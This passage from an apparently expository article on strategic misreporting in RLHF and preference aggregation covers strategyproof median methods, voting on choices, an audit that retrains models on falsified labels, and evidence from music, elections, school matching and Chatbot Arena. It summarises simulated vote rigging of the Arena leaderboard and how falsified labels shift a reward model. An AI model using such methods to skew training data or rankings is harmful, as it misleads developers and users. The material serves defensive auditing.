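4. Score each policy by how well it does under the least favourable of these medians.
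5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The method requires that policies can combine any achievable average level of one feature with any achievable average levels of the others, so that the achievable averages form a box. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative, so the labelers in effect vote on each feature.

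Suppose a policy can set a feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and three labelers give it weights of 1, 0.3 and −2. The median weight, 0.3, is positive, so the system sets the feature to 1. The third labeler can't change this by reporting −100, and the other two already have what they want. But the weights add up to −0.7, so total welfare would be higher with the feature at −1. Like other medians, this one protects against misreporting by ignoring how strong each person's preference is.

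Without the box, labelers can manipulate the median. Actions $a$ and $b$ again have features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), and three labelers might have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.5, 0.2). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so $a$ scores 0.5 and $b$ scores 0.45. The first labeler prefers $b$, by 0.75 to 0.7, and can get it chosen by reporting (1, 0). This lowers the second median to 0.2 and $a$'s score to 0.4, below $b$'s. The total true utility falls from 1.85 to about 1.58.

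This is a serious limitation for language models, because improving many of their qualities makes others worse. For instance, adding detail to an answer makes it longer.

Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. With $d$ features, $n$ comparisons per labeler and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails, labeler $i$ can gain at most

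$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that the system could choose. Bounds of this kind usually require good data only about the best policy. Here the data must cover all policies, because a lie could lead to any of them. To halve the bound, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each labeler.

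The paper also limits how far average welfare falls below its maximum:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c'\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $c'$ is another constant, and $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. The limit still holds if labelers exaggerate the size of their weights without changing the signs. If the number of labelers doubles, keeping the second term from growing takes about four times as many comparisons from each labeler, or eight times as many in total.

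The other term accounts for the gap between the median weight and the average one. Adding labelers shrinks this gap only if the median and the average are the same in the population. They differ in the Pell Grant example. Most students give the information a weight of −1, so the median stays at −1 however many labelers take part, while the average is 1.2. The method would therefore leave the information out, as pooled RLHF does.

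*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions only mathematical results in its NeurIPS 2025 abstract, so a developer should test the method on real comparisons before relying on it.

### Voting on choices instead of features

The box becomes unnecessary if people vote on the choices themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, but they look at what a model does after its release. They represent its work as a series of queries, each a choice between two responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two responses' features in query $z$. A model with weights $\theta$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, and its impact is

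$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta) - \tfrac12\right)\right]$$

The impact is the average amount of each feature that the model delivers, minus the average amount that choosing by coin toss would deliver. A person's welfare is the sum of the impact on each feature multiplied by that person's weight for it. For example, if every query is a choice between $a$ and $b$ and the model always picks $a$, the impact is (−1/8, 1/4). Labeler 1, who has weights (1, 0), is 1/8 worse off than with coin tosses, and labeler 2, who has weights (0, 1), is 1/4 better off.

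The achievable impacts form a convex set, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the impact space. They prove that exactly one model produces each impact inside this set, ignoring differences in weights that affect no query. A designer can therefore decide how much welfare each person should get, within what is possible, and then calculate the model that delivers it.

One way to choose an impact is to hold a vote on each query. The system infers from each person's reported weights which response they would pick, and counts that as their vote. The voting rule can differ between queries, but an extra vote for a response must never make it less likely to be chosen, and a response that gets every vote must be chosen. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, as in issue-by-issue voting, because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, which makes their preferences separable.

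In the three-labeler example, where labeler 1 could manipulate the median, a majority vote chooses $b$ because two of the three prefer it. Labeler 1 gains nothing under this rule by reporting (1, −1), since that report still counts as a vote for $b$.

As before, the guarantee holds only for choices between two options. A language model has far more than two possible replies, so to apply the guarantee, a developer would have to break generation into two-way choices, and people's preferences would have to add up across those choices.

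Random dictatorship is a special case of these voting rules, in which each response's probability equals the share of people who prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the developer doesn't have to hold a lottery or train a model for each person. Because a model's replies are random, one model with suitable weights can give each person the same average welfare as the lottery would, though individual replies may differ. If the required impact lies on the edge of the impact space, a single model can only come arbitrarily close to it.

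### When pooled RLHF is strategyproof

Pooled RLHF can belong to this family. Suppose the training queries resemble those the model will face later, and the model picks responses with exactly the probabilities fitted to the labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the model then has the same impact as a system that answers each query by drawing a labeler at random and copying that person's answer. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, and each labels the same share of every type of query, this procedure is random dictatorship.

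If labelers are inconsistent, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they gain by answering more decisively than they feel. If both answered honestly, labeler 1 would pick $b$ over $a$ in 56% of comparisons and labeler 2 in 38%, so the model would choose $b$ 47% of the time. If labeler 1 always picks $b$, this rises to 69%. Labeler 1's expected utility rises from 0.62 to 0.67, but total expected utility falls from 0.88 to 0.83.

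In the Borda result, a labeler who always picked the preferred response could gain by falsely choosing C over B. That is consistent with the result here because the two make different assumptions about what happens after the fit. If the model copies the fitted probabilities, it will sometimes have to choose between B and C, and the false answers make it choose C more often, which hurts the labeler who lied. If the developer instead trains the model to give only the highest-scoring response, the model never makes that choice, so the lie doesn't hurt the labeler in this way.

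RLHF usually pushes a model towards high scores while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, so real systems probably fall between these two cases. An auditor should therefore examine the final model as well as the reward model.

### Welfare losses in real data

Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated how much of the best possible welfare random dictatorship would lose in each of their four sets of real choices:

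| Decision | Welfare lost | Average split of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83–17 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 80–20 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76–24 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 70–30 |

The loss was larger where opinion was more evenly divided. None of the losses came close to the worst case, but 42% is still a lot. However, a designer could reach the best possible total only if everyone reported honestly to a system that maximized it. If people would lie to such a system, the true loss from random dictatorship is smaller than the table's figures.

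The figures also depend on how well weighted sums describe people's preferences. Weighted sums predicted 88% of held-out choices about kidneys but only 60% in trolley problems, where guessing gets 50%. Adding squared features clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys. When the utilities with squared features were correct, using the simpler ones to choose the best model lost at most 4% of welfare in any dataset.

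Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated strength of preference from how consistently people chose, so these totals also give more weight to decisive people.

In the language-model data from 2,387 people, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the welfare-maximizing model each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also consider maximizing total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. Anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum gets extra weight. This protects minorities if reports are honest, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly the model would treat them.

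### An audit by retraining

A developer can test a training procedure directly by inserting false preference reports into the data. The auditor must know the labelers' honest preferences reasonably well, so simulated labelers are a good place to start.

1. Estimate each labeler's utility function $u_j$ from their honest answers, and train a model $\pi$ on everyone's answers.
2. Pick one labeler, $i$, and search for the lie that would help $i$ most. Candidates include answering more decisively, ranking a strong rival last, and claiming to care about an irrelevant feature. A small reward model can screen many lies cheaply.
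3. Relabel $i$'s comparisons according to the best lie found. Keep the pairs, the number of answers and everyone else's data the same.
4. Retrain the model to get $\pi'$. Repeat both training runs with several random seeds.
5. Evaluate both models on new prompts, using the honest utilities, and calculate

$$\text{gain}_i = u_i(\pi') - u_i(\pi), \qquad \text{loss}_{-i} = \sum_{j\ne i}\bigl(u_j(\pi) - u_j(\pi')\bigr)$$

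6. Repeat the test for other labelers, including some with unusual preferences.

For labelers 1 and 2 and actions $a$ and $b$, labeler 1's best lie has these effects:

| Procedure | Gain to labeler 1 | Loss to labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward functions; choose the highest total | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pooled comparisons; always give the higher-scoring action | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pooled comparisons; copy the fitted probabilities | 0.05 | 0.11 |
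| Vote on each choice | 0 | 0 |

Removing a labeler's data instead of falsifying it might save an auditor effort, but it can miss a serious weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues use removal to measure each person's influence, comparing everyone's welfare with and without that person's data. In the example with eleven labelers, the system chooses $a$ with or without the eleventh labeler's data, yet that labeler can reduce the group's welfare by 99% by lying.

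Noise is a bigger practical problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's influence on one another twice, each time from a random half of everyone's answers. For kidney allocation, with about 480 comparisons per person, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.90. In the other datasets, with 45 to 69 comparisons per person, the correlations were 0.46 for food distribution, 0.39 for language-model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. An auditor with fifty answers from each labeler therefore can't say much about any one of them, and should collect more answers or average the results over many labelers. As a baseline, the auditor should also retrain on a fresh set of honest answers from labeler $i$. If this changes $i$'s utility as much as the lie does, the auditor can't conclude from the test that lying benefits $i$.

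Checking for suspicious labels cannot replace retraining. In the kidney data, people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions, so someone who falsified a few percent of their answers would look normal.

In a large system, the effect of one person's lie may be too small to measure, so the auditor should also change the labels given by groups of people with similar preferences, each making up 1% or 5% of all labelers. Dividing a group's effect by its size doesn't reliably give the effect of one person's lie. Among the five labelers above, one liar tied A with B and a second made A win, but in a larger group the first few liars might change nothing.

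The same test works when people submit written opinions, for example for a language model to turn into a set of principles or a compromise statement. The auditor can rewrite one participant's text to sound more extreme or less willing to compromise, generate several new drafts, and ask all the participants to compare them with the old ones without knowing which is which.

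## Measuring whether people misreport

Retraining a model on false labels shows what a labeler could gain by lying, but not whether any labeler lies. Researchers have to study real people to find that out, but an honest report can look exactly like a lie. Suppose S1 gives A a 1 and both B and C a 0. S1 may be trying to stop B or may really value it at 0, and a thousand more reports like this wouldn't show which.

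A test has to change something that would affect a strategic report but not an honest one, such as the aggregation rule, what people believe about it, or whether the outcome affects them. If researchers assign these conditions at random, each group has the same preferences on average, so preferences can't explain a large difference between the groups' reports. Researchers can also look for reports that hardly any real preference could explain. In a laboratory, they can pay people different amounts for different outcomes, so they know which outcome each person should prefer.

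### An experiment with a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence a recommendation algorithm. The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour did not affect what they heard. On a real platform, pressing "like" more often also changes which songs a person gets, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

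Cen and colleagues told half the participants that the algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, each participant also got one of three descriptions of the algorithm: that it would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, that it would pay more attention to listening time, or nothing new. The average effects per session were:

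| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of recommendations, against no promise | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| "Likes matter", against no description | +2.9 | No significant change | No significant change |
| "Listening time matters", against no description | −3.0 | No significant change | No significant change |

People who were told that likes mattered used likes and dislikes 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who were told that listening time mattered. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. Cen and colleagues also expected the second group to vary their listening time more, by staying with songs they wanted and leaving the others quickly. The second group did so, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

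Cen and colleagues argue that the results can't be explained by participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, so those who expected recommendations couldn't know that others didn't. They also clicked more on buttons that nobody had mentioned. People who heard about listening time used fewer likes, though their instructions didn't mention likes. The promise of recommendations also affected age groups differently, with participants under 35 mostly skipping more songs and older ones mostly using the other buttons.

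This argument is more convincing for the promise than for the descriptions, which produced the more striking comparison in the abstract. If people used more likes because they wanted better recommendations, the descriptions should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no such interaction. They suggest that participants already assumed, from other platforms, that likes matter most, but people who were just following instructions would have produced the same pattern. The promise, by contrast, had a larger effect on people who often used music services, adding 4.7 likes and dislikes compared with 1.5 for occasional users, as one would expect if people with more to gain try harder.

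Even so, using "like" more often isn't necessarily misreporting. Someone who presses it for every song they enjoy, instead of every third one, gives the system more true information. The clearest examples of misreporting come from the survey after the experiment. One participant hated a song but pressed "like" anyway to get more punk music. Another said they sometimes don't press "like" for a song they enjoy, to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

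About 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour like this on real platforms, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% average had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

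The experiment itself can't show how many people adapted. An average increase of 3.6 could mean that everyone used the buttons three or four more times, or that a third of them used the buttons about eleven more times and the rest didn't change. The experiment also measured people who were shaping only their own recommendations. A listener and a music service both want the listener to hear good songs, so a false "like" may help them both. When S1 lies about B, S1 gains but S2 and S3 lose. People may be less willing to lie when it hurts others, or they may have a stronger motive to lie, so a designer shouldn't assume that the 47% applies to a shared decision.

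### Later evidence from feeds

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) later surveyed 591 people about TikTok and Netflix. 53% of TikTok users and 54% of Netflix users said that they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of the same kind of content. These figures are close to the earlier 47%, but the study repeated only the survey, not the randomized experiment. The figures also include people who use the button honestly, such as those who give a thumbs-up to a film they enjoyed because they want more films like it.

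Some people also try to shape what others see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users in the United States. Sixty-eight had interacted with content to influence their own recommendations, and 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's. Of the 20 who had interacted with content to influence other people's recommendations, 16 wanted to promote creators or causes they liked. Of the 20 who had avoided content for the same reason, eight wanted to keep harmful material from spreading.

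False reports of this kind can help the people they affect. Fedorova and colleagues analyse a system that predicts everyone's tastes from a few broad patterns, so it misses the preferences of a small group with unusual tastes. If enough mainstream users overrate an item that the small group likes, the system starts to account for that group's preferences, and nobody's recommendations get worse. If the mainstream users exaggerate too much, however, the system will wrongly treat them as members of the small group. A designer who discovers misreporting should therefore also measure its effect on welfare before deciding whether to stop it.

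On a live platform, the effects of unusual behaviour can also outlast the behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the change, and users' feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. A burst of false reports could have similarly lasting effects, which an evaluation would miss if it stopped when the reports returned to normal.

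### Votes on a shared outcome

Researchers can ask voters to try other voting rules on the day of a presidential election, though they can't randomly change the rules of the election itself. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon did this at four polling stations during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election (*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, 2020). In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, 661 volunteers filled in an approval ballot and graded the 11 candidates on a randomly assigned scale, either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

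In theory, strategic voters in a large election give only the highest and lowest grades. Only 11.7% of ballots on the four-grade scale and 4.5% on the six-grade scale fit this pattern. The figures rise to 18% and 8.7% if we count only the grades for the five candidates with a serious chance of winning, for whom exaggeration would have been useful.

Someone who deliberately uses only the extremes should ignore any extra grades in between. Ballots using only the extremes were less than half as common on the longer scale, so many people who cast them on the shorter scale had probably just rounded an honest opinion. But 8.7% isn't an upper limit on misreporting, because these figures don't include voters who lower one rival and grade everyone else honestly.

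An extreme grade can also be sincere. Among voters who didn't approve of Marine Le Pen, 7% gave her a middle grade on either scale. Among those who didn't approve of Emmanuel Macron, 40% gave him a middle grade on the shorter scale and 45% on the longer one. Both candidates had a serious chance of winning, so a purely strategic voter would have given both extreme grades. The difference more likely reflects stronger dislike of Le Pen.

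Sincere grading reduced some voters' influence. Nearly everyone gave somebody the lowest grade, but 16% of voters on the four-grade scale and 35% on the six-grade scale gave nobody the highest. A voter whose best grade is 3 out of 5 can shift the difference between two candidates by up to 3 points, while a voter who uses the full scale can shift it by up to 5. Range normalization would restore the first voter's influence by stretching their grades to the full scale, but it would discard their opinion that no candidate deserved a 5.

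Relabeling the grades also changed the results, without giving anyone a new reason to lie. In Strasbourg, some volunteers used the grades 0, 1 and 2, and others used −1, 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the grades on the second scale makes the two comparable. Jacques Cheminade, who was little known, then averaged 0.14 on the first scale and 0.37 on the second. Le Pen's average hardly moved, from 0.15 to 0.18, so Cheminade went from just below her to well above. Apparently people were reluctant to give a negative grade to someone they knew little about.

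The main weakness of this evidence is that the experimental votes didn't count, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if such a rule became official, because parties and the media would discuss how to use it. Their results show that people like to express nuanced opinions when their votes don't count, but a designer can't infer that they would still do so in a close contest.

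More is at stake on public leaderboards for AI models. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine the models' ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Under the definition used so far, someone who votes for a worse answer to raise a favoured model's rank is misreporting. This isn't sabotage, because the voter wants a particular result.

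In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to simulate vote rigging. They found that a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised a model by one place, while rigged votes raised it by 15. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect a model's rank.

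Min and colleagues, who had warned the site in September 2024, simulated false votes offline to see how far they could move the ranking. The simulation doesn't measure how many real votes are false. The site's operator could investigate this by occasionally showing users pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Honest users would usually choose the better answer, whereas someone promoting a particular model would keep choosing that model's answers even when they were worse.

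### Misreporting when honesty is best

People also misreport when they have nothing to gain from it. Much of the evidence comes from deferred acceptance, a procedure that assigns applicants to schools, universities or jobs:

1. Applicants rank the programmes, and the system applies to each person's first choice.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
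3. The system applies to the next choice of everyone who has been rejected. A programme may now drop someone it had kept in favour of a better applicant.
4. The process stops when no rejected applicant has any choices left.

An applicant whose first choice rejects them has the same chance at their second choice as if they had ranked it first. Applicants therefore lose nothing by ranking an unlikely option first, and an honest ranking is always best for them.

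Admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel offer an unusually clear test of misreporting, because some institutions offer the same course of study with and without funding, and applicants can rank the two versions separately. The funding comes with no conditions and is a sign of ability, and the procedure keeps rankings private. Yet in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found that applicants often ranked the unfunded version above the funded one. Hardly anyone could prefer to go without the money, so researchers can recognize the misreport without knowing anything else about the applicant. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher than these cases show, since most false rankings, such as placing a less attractive university first, look reasonable.

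Misreporting was more common among weaker applicants. In a laboratory experiment in *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim and colleagues also showed that people misreport more when they expect to be less desirable. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), a review of evidence from several countries, reports that a substantial share of participants misreport under deferred acceptance. People with lower cognitive ability and people who expect stronger competition do so more often. Perhaps they believe a bold request will count against them, as it might in an ordinary negotiation.

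How much an applicant loses from such a mistake depends on their chance of funding. Suppose someone values a funded place at 1 and an unfunded place on the same course at 0.7, but ranks the unfunded place first. They lose 0.3 if the programme would have offered them funding, and nothing if it would have offered only the unfunded place. With a 5% chance of funding, the expected loss is 0.015. Weaker applicants may misreport most often partly because their mistakes rarely hurt them. If so, a high rate of misreporting doesn't imply a large loss of welfare.

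Surveys are harder to interpret than these rankings. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) asked third-year students at an American medical school about the national match for hospital training posts, where honest rankings are also best. Of the 140 who replied, 63% said their view of their own competitiveness would influence their ranking at least moderately. That suggests a misunderstanding, but they were describing what they would do, not submitting real lists. In a 2021 reply about the survey, Schnapp and colleagues accepted that an applicant who moves a programme up after it shows strong interest isn't necessarily being irrational. The applicant may have learned that the programme would be a better place to work and come to prefer it.

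Bad advice can also lead people to misreport. In *A field evaluation of a matching mechanism*, Guillen, Kesten and colleagues (2022) describe the advice given to university applicants in New South Wales, Australia, as often confusing and misleading. They varied the advice in an online experiment with 832 observations, where ranking options honestly was always best. Since the advice didn't change which ranking was best, any effect it had on people's rankings must have come from what they understood or whom they trusted.

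A designer can use a strategyproof rule as a baseline to estimate how much misreporting is due to incentives. Suppose that 12% of people misreport their assigned values when the median decides, and 30% do when the mean decides. People gain nothing by misreporting under the median, so confusion or some other motive must explain the 12%. If people find the two rules equally easy to understand, roughly 18 percentage points of the 30% are due to the incentive to misreport under the mean.

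### People with no settled opinion

All of these tests assume that people have preferences to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in RLHF data express no real preference. They distinguish non-attitudes, where someone answers only because the task requires it, from constructed preferences, where someone forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. A genuine preference should remain fairly stable when the same person sees the question again or sees it reworded.

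In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as errors in carrying out the task. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view.

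In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person, who had no obvious reason to lie, rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the same request in different words at 0.

People who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, so these inconsistencies don't cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A systematic lean in one direction therefore doesn't prove strategic misreporting. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people improves a reward model, and doing so favours people with stricter views.

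Consistency tests also fail to detect people who understand the question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the designer didn't mean to ask. Liars can pass these tests too. In the earlier example with two actions, labeler 1 would choose $b$ over $a$ only 56% of the time if honest, but could gain by always choosing $b$. A developer who removed inconsistent labelers would keep the liar and might remove an honest labeler with the same preferences.

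### Language models that answer for people

AI delegates could change how often a system receives false reports, even if their users' own habits stay the same. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compares people with language-model "twins", which answer new questions on the basis of a person's earlier survey answers. The twins claimed to influence their feeds much more often than the people they represented:

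| Behaviour | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Use thumbs-up or thumbs-down to shape TikTok | 53% | 78% |
| Use thumbs-up or thumbs-down to shape Netflix | 54% | 99.5% |
| Skip faster or otherwise change behaviour on TikTok after unwanted content | 51% | 96% |
| The same on Netflix | 31% | 94% |

The twins had no feeds to shape, so their answers aren't evidence that language models misreport for their own benefit. At least 29% of the twins gave contradictory answers about TikTok, since about 51% said they never use it and 78% said they use its buttons strategically. For Netflix, the twins' answers about these buttons were almost uncorrelated with those of the people they represented.

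A developer who used such twins to estimate how common strategic behaviour is would therefore conclude that nearly every Netflix user behaves strategically, when only about half say they do. The twins also disagreed less than people did. In another part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, people and twins rated the fairness of an advertising plan from 1 to 9, and 63% of the twins chose 7, compared with 20% of the people. A system that relied on delegates like these could lose minority opinions even if no delegate was trying to influence the result.

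For agents that vote or bargain, a designer can run a more controlled test than is possible with people. The designer can tell an agent that A is worth 1 to its user, B 0.6 and C 0, ask it to report these values under different rules, and repeat the test many times, clearing the agent's memory each time. If the agent reports 0.6 for B when a random dictator decides but 0 when the highest total wins, the change in the rule explains the difference. The designer should also vary the instructions, since an agent told to "get the best result" may behave differently from one told to "represent the user accurately".

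### Running a pilot

A designer can combine several of these methods to learn how people will behave in a particular system. Participants might be randomly assigned to two groups, one that decides by adding range-normalized scores and one that decides by random dictatorship. In the first round, the designer could pay one participant $10 if A wins, $6 if B wins and nothing if C wins, with similar payments for the others. The designer would then know each person's true preferences and could count the misreports directly. But people may treat a few dollars as a game and behave differently when their moral convictions are at stake, so a second round should use their own preferences about real options, again with random assignment to the two rules.

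Asking some questions twice and explaining the rule more clearly to half of the people would help to identify the cause of any unexpected answers:

| Likely cause | Same question again | Change of incentive | Clearer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, settled preference | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| No settled opinion | Answer varies | No consistent shift | Answer still varies |
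| Lie for gain | Same answer | Shifts towards what pays | May lie more skilfully |
| Misunderstanding of the rule | Usually the same answer | Little or erratic change | Moves towards the truth |

These patterns are clearer for groups than for individuals. One person who changes an answer might have thought about it more carefully or clicked the wrong button. Even for groups, the pilot has to be fairly large. Suppose people's scores for B have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the incentive lowers the average score by 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about 570 people under each rule. If the average falls by 0.1, about 140 under each rule are enough.

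If the participants know one another, the designer should assign whole teams or communities to a rule instead of individuals. Otherwise, someone who discovers a useful lie could tell people under the other rule, and the difference between the two groups would shrink. Assigning whole teams also lets the designer observe organized misreporting, which a test on strangers would miss. But it requires more people, because members of the same team tend to give similar answers.
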